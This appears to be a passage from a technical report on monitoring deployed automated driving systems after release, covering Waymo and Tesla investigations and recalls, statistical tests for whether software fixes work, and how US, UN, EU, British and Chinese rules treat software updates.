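Reviewers also have to agree on how severe a near miss was. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, found that training and reference material made ratings more consistent. They point out that evasive manoeuvres are often sharper than the situation requires, so braking force is a poor substitute for judging how close the danger was.

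**A separate evaluator** can check far more drives than people can. Two evaluators that each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same faults. Building the second one with different training data and a different underlying model costs more but makes shared errors less likely. The random reviews can measure how often both fail on the same event. An evaluator that works after the drive can also use more computing power and run the recording backwards to identify an object from a later, clearer view, though it still depends on what the car's sensors captured.

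Fixed test scenarios let a developer compare versions under identical conditions, and keeping them secret stops engineers from training on them. An outside laboratory could hold the scenarios and report only a score. The scores still reveal something about the scenarios if the developer submits many candidates, and old scenarios gradually stop resembling current traffic. The laboratory therefore has to replace some of them regularly and run the old and new sets on the same version, so that a harder test is not mistaken for worse driving. It also has to tell the developer enough about a dangerous failure to repair it, after which that scenario can no longer serve as a secret test.

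Outside observers do not depend on the car's perception. Police officers can report violations, school staff can report cars that fail to stop for children, and riders can describe a frightening journey. These reports matter because a car should never knowingly break the law, so it may not recognise its own traffic offences as they happen. Perren and colleagues argue from this that a car cannot directly detect its own offences, which is too strong, since later analysis of a recording may reveal one. They also propose daily inspections for unexplained damage. If a car runs over someone's foot, there may be neither damage nor a log entry, so a public reporting line may be the only way to find out. Such a line will also bring in irrelevant reports, which someone has to investigate.

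### Changed inputs and changed performance

Developers can also look for change without defining a dangerous event. They can test whether the fleet is meeting different conditions, such as more rain or more cyclists, and whether the system is performing worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should treat these as separate tests with known error rates. It cites a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

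Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the distributions of the data before and after, and *M*₀ and *M*₁ the model's performance on them. The starting assumptions of the two tests are

- no change in the data: *p*₀ = *p*₁
- no unacceptable loss of performance: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ, where τ is the largest drop the user will tolerate.

Rejecting the first assumption doesn't mean anyone is in danger. Suppose the share of drives at night rises from 30.0% to 30.3%, with a million drives in each period. The sample is so large that this difference is highly statistically significant, but it hardly matters for safety. When a fleet expands into quiet suburbs, its inputs will change a lot, but its crash rate will probably fall.

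Performance can also worsen even when the inputs look the same. One form of this is what Dolin and colleagues call concept drift, in which the same input comes to have a different meaning. For example, pedestrians who have learned that robotaxis always yield look the same at the kerb as they did last year, but may behave differently.

The proposed procedure tests performance after it detects a change in the data, which suits a fixed model. But a retrained fleet can get worse on unchanged streets because its software has changed, so the developer should test performance after every release.

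When the software and conditions change together, running the old version on the new data helps separate their effects. Suppose the old version identified 95% of pedestrians correctly in summer and the new one identifies 93% in winter. If the old version identifies only 92% in the winter recordings, winter accounts for a loss of three points and the new software for a gain of one. This method works for recognising objects in recordings, but testing driving decisions requires a closed-loop simulator.

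### The shortage of correct answers

Measuring performance requires labels, which are the correct answers for a sample of cases. Some labels can be collected automatically. If the software predicts that a van will turn left, the recording soon shows whether it did. But a person has to judge whether a pass was safe, and an object that the software missed may have no label at all.

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 1,700 labelled cases from each period. If the developer tolerates a one-point drop and has to show that the fall is larger than that, it takes about 7,000 from each period. Detecting the two-point fall in a group that makes up 2% of a random sample, such as wheelchair users, takes about 85,000. Labelling extra cases from that group reduces the total needed, but someone has to find those cases first.

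*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, reports that many developers use changed inputs as a stand-in for changed performance because labels are scarce. Input tests can show without labels that the fleet is seeing more cyclists, but they cannot show whether cyclists now behave differently or whether the software handles them worse. A changed input is therefore best used to decide which drives people should label next.

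### The British framework and the industry's

In TRL's framework, the regulator sets a minimum list of data and indicators before deployment, and the manufacturer adds others to test the claims in its own safety case. The manufacturer investigates events, reports severe ones immediately and sends the regulator regular summaries of the rest. Perren and colleagues leave most of the interpretation to the manufacturer because few people outside the companies have the expertise. The regulator audits the manufacturer's processes and can check the company's account against reports from the police and the public.

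In *Best Practice for Continuous Monitoring and Improvement after Deployment*, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), an industry group, advises companies that develop automated vehicles to monitor their fleets continuously, use the data to check their original assumptions about risk, and look for both known and unknown changes in the surroundings. An earlier AVSC document recommends predictive safety metrics, and a companion AVSC report covers risks from planned and unplanned changes to a fleet's design or operation.

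Both approaches check the safety assessment made before deployment against what happens on the road. The industry guidance covers driverless fleets more generally, while TRL's detailed analysis covers slow shuttles, though TRL intends the framework to extend to other vehicles. TRL's version protects better against a company overlooking its own faults because it brings in outside evidence and a regulator with the power to act. However, Perren and colleagues acknowledge that companies may report less openly if the data they report can lead to penalties, and suggest treating prompt, voluntary reporting as a reason for leniency.

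Neither document shows that such monitoring works in practice. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". Comparable figures for human drivers are also lacking. TRL's *Outcome Reporting* recommends measuring the same leading indicators among human drivers in similar settings, perhaps with cameras in existing commercial fleets. Without that baseline, a regulator can tell whether a robotaxi's close passes are becoming more common, but not whether a human driver would have had fewer.

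## Investigating a signal and checking the fix

When a sequential test raises an alarm, the developer knows that something may be wrong, but not what. Investigators have to confirm the cases, look for similar ones, judge what caused them and estimate how much harm they could do. The developer may have to restrict its cars before the investigation is finished.

### From signal to action

To confirm a case, investigators check the logs to see whether the system was driving, which version it was running and whether another report describes the same event. They also need a written definition of a case, or the count will depend on who is counting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo during an investigation of its cars passing stopped school buses, used a definition that covered any pass while the bus's stop arm was out or while the bus was preparing to load or finishing.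 A broad definition may include some harmless events, but it gives a company less room to leave out embarrassing ones.

The search for similar cases should use several sources. NHTSA asked Waymo for complaints, field reports, lawsuits and citations from the previous three years, and for how the company first learned of each incident. A developer can also search its logs for cars that moved while a stop arm was out, but this misses cases where the software didn't detect the arm. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that can record these cases because they don't depend on the car's software.

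Some problems affect several companies. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to the whole industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

A rough estimate of the harm can be enough to decide how fast to act. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a week and wrongly passes one in 500, and a child is crossing during one in 50 of those passes. The cars then make 20 wrongful passes a week, with a child in the road about once every two and a half weeks. The cars may still detect and avoid the child, but the operator should act without waiting for an injury.

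| Response | Typical speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict where or when the cars drive | Hours | The fault remains and may appear outside the restricted area |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Days | Old faults return along with the old software |
| Retrain or patch the software | Weeks | The fix may miss some causes or create a regression |
| Recall | Weeks, often after the fix | Filing the recall does not show that the remedy works |

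In the United States, a recall is a formal process in which a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and commits to a remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall that began with a restriction on where cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected what might be impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but kept going. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

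### Judging cause in a patient and in a car

Doctors cannot observe what would have happened without the drug, so they consider when the reaction began, what else could explain it, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took it again. The Naranjo scale, a common checklist, turns ten such questions into a score. A reaction that started after the patient took the drug scores 2, improvement after stopping adds 1, and the absence of another likely cause adds 2. The total of 5 counts as "probable". If the reaction returns when the patient restarts the drug, the score rises to 7, but "definite" requires at least 9. Restarting the drug is informative, but doctors can rarely justify it after a serious reaction.

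Engineers can safely repeat a crash by loading the recorded scene into a simulator. They first run the version that crashed, to check that the simulation reproduces the crash, and then run an earlier version from the same starting point. If the earlier version avoids the crash in nearly every run and the newer one usually does not, a change between the two probably contributed. Swapping one component at a time can narrow the search, though it may only trace the problem to a retrained model without showing what that model learned wrongly.

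Replay is much weaker evidence about which version is safer overall. Suppose two versions each crash in 10 of the same million dangerous situations, with no overlap. If engineers replay only the old version's crashes, the new version avoids all of them and looks perfect. Replaying only the new version's crashes would make the old version look perfect instead. To compare the two fairly, engineers need to select scenes without regard to which version failed.

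The result also depends on how simulated people behave. If a new version of a Level 2 system would have warned the driver three seconds earlier, the simulation must include an assumption about whether the driver would have looked up and braked. The necessary sensor data may also be missing. For example, a car that stored only processed video may not have kept the information needed to test an update that improves how the software uses raw camera signals.

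### Tesla's system in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) shows how long these steps can take. Most of the dates below come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts to rely on cameras without radar, and develops software to detect when the cameras cannot see well |
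| 28 November 2023 | A fatal crash occurs |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash under the SGO |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to the detection software |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, based on four reported crashes |
| April 2025 | Tesla says that "direct photon-counting" removes the problem of glare |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the investigation to an engineering analysis, with nine crashes |
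| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a new request for information |
| 12 August 2026 | Tesla's answers are due |

Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened. The SGO deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash, so the gap alone does not prove that Tesla broke the rule. Work on the update began a day after the report, which suggests a connection but could be a coincidence.

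In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and it probably would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so the agency could not compare cars with and without it.

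The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling meant it could not uniformly identify crashes that happened with the system engaged. NHTSA thought this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

*NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the upgraded investigation covers 3.2 million Teslas, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA has to complete this stage before it can seek a recall, but opening it does not mean the agency has found the system defective.

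### What NHTSA had to ask Tesla

Ordinary crash reports lack much of what an investigator needs. In its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version and firmware in each car at the time of its crash, and whether the car had either of two named updates. It also asked Tesla to assess whether photon-counting would have improved the system's response in each crash, or to explain why Tesla could not tell.

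To measure exposure, NHTSA requested monthly mileage since July 2024, split by car model and driving mode, including manual driving. This would let it calculate crash rates with the system on and off. But NHTSA did not ask for miles on each software version, which it would need to compare releases, or for miles in fog and glare. In the school-bus case, it asked for a more precise measure of exposure, the number of times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. Each car's total would still have to be split by software version to test a fix.

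The agency also asked what Tesla means by "regressions", a metric that appears often in the company's internal documents, and whether the definition has changed. Suppose a new version does worse than the old one in 400 test scenes, but much worse in only 30 of them. A company could honestly count 400 regressions or 30. If it switched from the first definition to the second between releases, the count could fall sharply even if the software had not improved.

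NHTSA asked Tesla for the expected and actual reductions in crashes from each relevant change, which is useful because it makes the company compare its forecast with the result. The agency also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test two parts of the detection software, and how many correct and false detections each part made.

Changes outside the driving model can also matter. In 2024 Tesla changed a warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and what testing Tesla had done to check whether drivers would still notice the warning. Replaying the driving software alone would not show how the change affects drivers.

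### Waymo and the school buses

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school-bus fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo had previously designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The fault arose because the new predictions interacted with the older design, much as Eprex's new stabiliser had interacted with its old stoppers.

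Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus, but the company only later recognised it as part of a pattern. In October, engineers studying a rise in such passes found the cause. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October after a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's account does not give a precise enough date for the engineers' discovery to establish whether it came before the investigation opened.

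On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release an urgent update, which reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Returning to the software from before 20 August might have been quicker but would have undone the release's improvements. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions. It decided on a recall on 2 December, after the cars had the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

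The Austin school district counted five more illegal school bus passings in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cases may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the 1 December case could not have. Education Week (2026) reported that cameras on Austin's buses recorded another on 19 December, as a child prepared to cross.

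An incident on 12 January 2026 shows why fixing one cause may not be enough. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

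The November update stopped cars from moving off to get out of a bus's way. It may have done that perfectly, but it didn't prevent this pass, which followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. A simulation of the driving software that supplied the correct answer would miss the problem. The developer has to test the remote assistants and the information on their screens as part of the system.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

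That is good evidence that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The fault had been widespread for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If there were 15 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 30 school weeks, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of bus encounters before and after it, and the cause of each later incident.

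Waymo's reply is not strong evidence either. The company says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That period includes the summer holidays, when there are few school buses to pass. A citation also requires someone to notice the violation and act on it, and the first known event in 2025 did not lead to a citation.

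Waymo may replace its software several times before the NTSB finishes its full investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also entered freeway construction zones again after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

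Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began updating the software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said the Route 101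 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that the first recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix yet.

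The June update did not prevent every entry, but the public evidence does not show whether the November entries repeated an earlier failure or involved a new one. If Waymo had tested the update only on closures like those in April and May, the update could have passed every test and still failed at a different arrangement of cones. Keeping cars off freeways is a more dependable short-term remedy because it does not require the software to recognise a closure.

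### When complaints fade

A fall in complaints is weak evidence that a fix worked. One example is NHTSA's investigation of "phantom braking", in which Teslas slowed suddenly for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) summarises the case, which covered 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022.

Complaints to NHTSA grew from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened its investigation. Drivers typically said their cars lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Tesla released updates that February and March to address the problem. Incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before NHTSA closed the case that June.

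The updates may have helped, but publicity was also fading. NHTSA found that complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of its investigation and media coverage. Owners may also have got used to the braking, stopped using the system or sold their cars, and those who had already complained had little reason to complain again. Suppose 1,000 drivers experience phantom braking every month. If 5% complain when publicity is high and 0.2% complain four years later, monthly complaints fall from 50 to 2 even if the cars haven't improved.

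The number of complaints also depends on where people send them. NHTSA counted 1,182 incidents from complaints it received and 25,731 from Tesla, about 22 times as many. An outsider with access only to the public complaints would have seen a small part of the problem.

NHTSA closed the case partly because complaints had fallen, but also because it had identified no collisions, the cars had stayed in their lanes, and drivers had typically overridden the braking by pressing the accelerator. These are reasonable grounds for treating the hazard as low. The agency also said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The two later fatal crashes that Popa described do not establish whether one exists, because Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped.

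Tesla could measure phantom braking more directly from its logs. For each software version, it could count how often per million miles a car slowed suddenly with no vehicle ahead and the driver then pressed the accelerator. People would need to review a sample, because the software that braked for a shadow might also have recorded the shadow as an obstacle.

### Testing whether a fix works

A developer should test a fix on events that engineers did not use to make it. The developer can set these events aside before retraining begins, keeping all clips of the same event together so that no held-out event also appears in the training data. A small held-out set provides only weak evidence. If a fix passes all 10 of 10 independent held-out events, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for such events is still about 26%. If it passes 60 of 60, the bound is about 5%.

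The developer should also test for the opposite mistake. A car that has learned to wait for school buses might wait behind one that has broken down, blocking an ambulance. A car that slows for possible construction zones might slow on an open freeway because of a few stray cones. NHTSA raised this kind of trade-off in its July letter, when it asked Tesla whether changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility had made the system miss more real hazards. The developer therefore needs to run the full set of regression tests as well as the new ones.

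The fix then needs to be used on the road on enough occasions when the fault could appear. If cars wrongly passed one bus in 500 before the fix, it takes 1,500 encounters without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is lower. Showing a tenfold improvement takes 15,000. At 10,000 encounters a week, the fleet from the first example could reach that in a week and a half during term, but is unlikely to reach it in July. If monitoring catches only half of the wrongful passes, 15,000 encounters with no detected failure show only that the true rate is probably below one in 2,500.

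Keeping cars off freeways makes a fix harder to check, because the cars no longer encounter freeway closures. If the old software entered one closure in 2,000, the new software would have to pass 6,000 without entering any to show an improvement. Twenty test cars with human supervisors, each passing five closures a night, would need 60 nights. Simulation can shorten the wait only if it reproduces the closures that the software mishandles. A developer that cannot wait could return a few cars to the freeway first and remove them again if one enters a closure.

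It helps to decide before the release what would count as failure, because a company may otherwise explain away each new incident as a separate problem. The incidents may turn out to have different causes, as they may in the school-bus case, but the people outside the car face the same danger. The developer should track both the fault it repaired and the harmful event, whatever its cause.

These checks have to continue after the next update, because retraining can bring back a fault that an earlier update removed. Waymo's school-bus recall covers software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. The cars that passed buses in 2026 were running later software, so investigators need to know the exact software version in each case to tell whether the original fix failed or a later release introduced a new fault.

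## What regulators require when a deployed system changes

The August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses did not need a US regulator's approval, and neither did the November update meant to fix the problem. Regulators in Europe, Japan and many other places would have treated both releases differently because they use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle model before anyone may sell it and can ask about later changes.

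| Rules | Before an update | While the system is in use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle law | No approval or notice | Crash reports, and a recall if there is a safety defect | In force |
| UN rules on Level 2 systems | Approval if the update affects what an authority approved | Incident notices and yearly reports | In force |
| UN regulation on ADSs | Similar, but thresholds unsettled | Monitoring, incident reports and periodic reports | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
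| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Left largely to later regulations | Monitoring, with power to suspend or withdraw permission | Full start planned for late 2027 |
| China | Filing, plus approval for ADS functions | Supervision and recall | In force, with a new ADS standard from July 2027 |
| US change plans for medical AI | None for changes approved in advance | Reports of harm and malfunctions | In use |
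| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment for substantial changes that were not planned | Monitoring plan and serious-incident reports | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028; mostly excludes vehicles |

### The United States

Under US law, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but do not yet include a test of how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. A company can therefore retrain its software and send it to every car without telling the agency, as long as the update does not disable required equipment. If the new version has a safety defect, the company must file a recall, even if another update has already fixed it.

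According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), following up with companies on crash reports helped the agency open seven investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. The agency can therefore act on these reports, but only after crashes have happened.

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it would start writing performance requirements for ADSs, and the project appeared on the government's rulemaking agenda that July. The agency wants to define "behavioral competencies", things an ADS must be able to do, and objective tests for them. Officials aim to finish before the current presidential term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That may be optimistic, because the project was still at the pre-rule stage in July, and the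 law firm Sidley writes in its summary, *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), that it is unclear whether the standards will be final by then.

The new standard also needs to specify whether a company has broken the law if its car passes the driving test when new but a retrained model would fail it two years later. This question mostly doesn't arise with a brake test. US standards apply to a vehicle when it is sold, and a separate rule forbids manufacturers from knowingly disabling required safety features afterwards.

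NHTSA already supervises some changes in vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards. In July 2026 it granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Exemptions used to carry at most one fixed set of terms for the vehicle's life. NHTSA found this impractical for an automated driving system, which may start at low speed in one district and later do much more. It now issues "operational authorizations" that match what the system can currently do, and it can revise them. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption over major safety problems, according to Carrier Management (2026).

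These authorizations give NHTSA some control over Zoox's expansion, but the agency's notice does not describe approving each software release. The authorizations also do not cover robotaxis with ordinary controls, which can meet the standards without an exemption. NHTSA has withdrawn an earlier proposal, AV STEP, which would have created a voluntary national programme for overseeing ADSs, with regular reporting by the companies that joined.

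### The UN rules

Members of the 1958 Agreement, including Japan and most European countries, recognise one another's type approvals. The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, a separate treaty that produces global technical regulations. Each country then decides how to adopt those regulations.

UN Regulation 156, made under the older treaty, governs software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs a new or extended approval before release. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update but must keep records that the authority can audit. An identifier links the car's software to its approval and changes only when the approval does. Two releases with differently trained models could therefore share an identifier if the manufacturer judged that the retraining did not affect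 the approval. This makes the identifier too coarse for monitoring, because a change expected to be harmless can still cause a regression.

UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires the manufacturer to monitor its system in use, notify the approval authority of safety-critical events, and report at least once a year. A second series of amendments was adopted in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), but still has to pass a six-month period for objections.

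A new UN regulation on ADSs is at the same stage. According to the depositary notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the regulation, provisionally number 185, will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, and a safety case is its structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. UN News (2026) reports that the management system must pass an audit and cover the ADS's whole life.

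This approach suits a retrained system better than a single test because the authority can ask how the company decides that any new version is fit for release. But the hardest questions about updates remain open. A May 2026 list of unfinished work published by GlobalAutoRegs includes system updates, the thresholds for them, and how monitoring in use will work in practice. According to Connected Automated Driving, the EU-funded project CERTAIN is designing such a monitoring system, partly because periodic roadworthiness inspections were not made for this kind of software.

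The United States voted for the parallel global regulation on 24 June 2026, but the vote did not impose new duties on US companies. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can explain in writing if it finds that it cannot.

### The European exemption for Tesla

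Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules, if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The European Commission must authorise an EU-wide approval. Until it decides, the national authority can grant a provisional approval for its own territory, which other member states may accept in theirs. This allowed the Dutch authority, RDW, to approve Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, before an EU-wide decision.

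Tesla asked for five exemptions from Regulation 171. Two would let the system start manoeuvres without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, one on highways and one on other roads. The other three would let it start a manoeuvre despite warnings that the driver is distracted, corner harder than the rules allow, and sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic. Tesla argues that a neural network trained on human driving does not fit rules written for deterministic software.

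Tesla's evidence includes 793,000 miles driven by its engineers in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the rates implied by Tesla's own figures, manually driven Teslas in Europe would average fewer than 0.5 major collisions over that distance on any type of road. The company also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate of 98.9% at roundabouts. These tests are more useful for judging updates because engineers can repeat the same routes with each new version, although a model could gradually become tuned to them.

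A system's software can still change under an exemption. Most of Tesla's fleet data come from driving in 2025, so the authority needs new results for each later version.

The EU has had separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires documents showing that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life, and a safety management system to keep it that way.

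### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The government must monitor how these vehicles perform and publish its findings. It can demand information, fine the company, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame, as air-accident investigators do.

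These are stronger powers than NHTSA has over an ordinary update, but most are not yet in use. The government plans to start the full regime in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail on updates depends on regulations made under the Act. If those regulations require a company to report an update only when it considers the change significant, Britain's rules will have the same weakness as the UN's.

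China exercises more control before release. Since 2022 its industry ministry has required carmakers to file over-the-air updates. If an update changes the approved technical specification, the carmaker must first test it and amend the model's permit. Updates to automated driving functions at Level 3 or above need the ministry's approval. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision of updates and recalls. A carmaker that repairs a safety defect over the air must file the repair as a recall. A mandatory standard for software updates has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

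China has also adopted a national standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new types and 1 July 2028 for all types.

Unlike US law, China's approval requirement gives the ministry a chance to stop a bad version before release, but the ministry may not recognise one. Approval tests are too short to reveal very rare faults, so the ministry would still need to monitor the cars afterwards.

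### Approving future changes in advance

For medical devices that use AI, the FDA instead lets the maker describe future modifications in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

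A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those X-rays sooner.

- The **description of modifications** lists what may change. The company intends to retrain the model on images from two more makes of scanner, but not to extend it to children.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how. It covers the collection and labelling of data, the retraining method, the tests and pass marks, and the release and monitoring of the new version. Here, the new version must detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs on each make of scanner, on images that engineers never used in training.
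- The **impact assessment** weighs benefits against risks. Training on the new scanners might make the model worse on the old ones, so the company has to explain how its tests would reveal that.

If a retrained version passes, the company documents the results, updates the instructions for users and releases it. If it fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. Extending the software's use to children would require a new application to the regulator.

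A plan should set a fixed minimum detection rate or compare each version with the original. If it instead let each version detect two percentage points fewer cases than the one before, detection could fall from 90% to 80% after five updates even though every version had passed.

A similar plan for a car could let a company retrain it to recognise more kinds of construction zone, but require a new application before the car uses freeways. The company could update the car quickly, and regulators would have a say in how it tests the updates. But driving is much broader than reading one kind of X-ray. A plan written beforehand would have caught Waymo's school-bus fault only if the protocol included that situation.

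Companies may also design their systems around the tests they agreed to. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising their driving scenarios for this reason. A change plan could also guard against this by fixing the pass marks in advance but letting the regulator choose some of the scenarios.

### The EU AI Act

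The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or as a safety component of a regulated product. Four of its articles directly concern systems that change.

Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on the market, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. The wording fits software that learns while in use. It less clearly covers a fleet whose developer retrains the model in a data centre and releases fixed versions, even though the loop can be just as harmful.

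Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This rule resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but the Act gives less detail about what the provider must specify. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

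Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This duty is narrower than the one in the Standing General Order, which applies regardless of what caused the crash.

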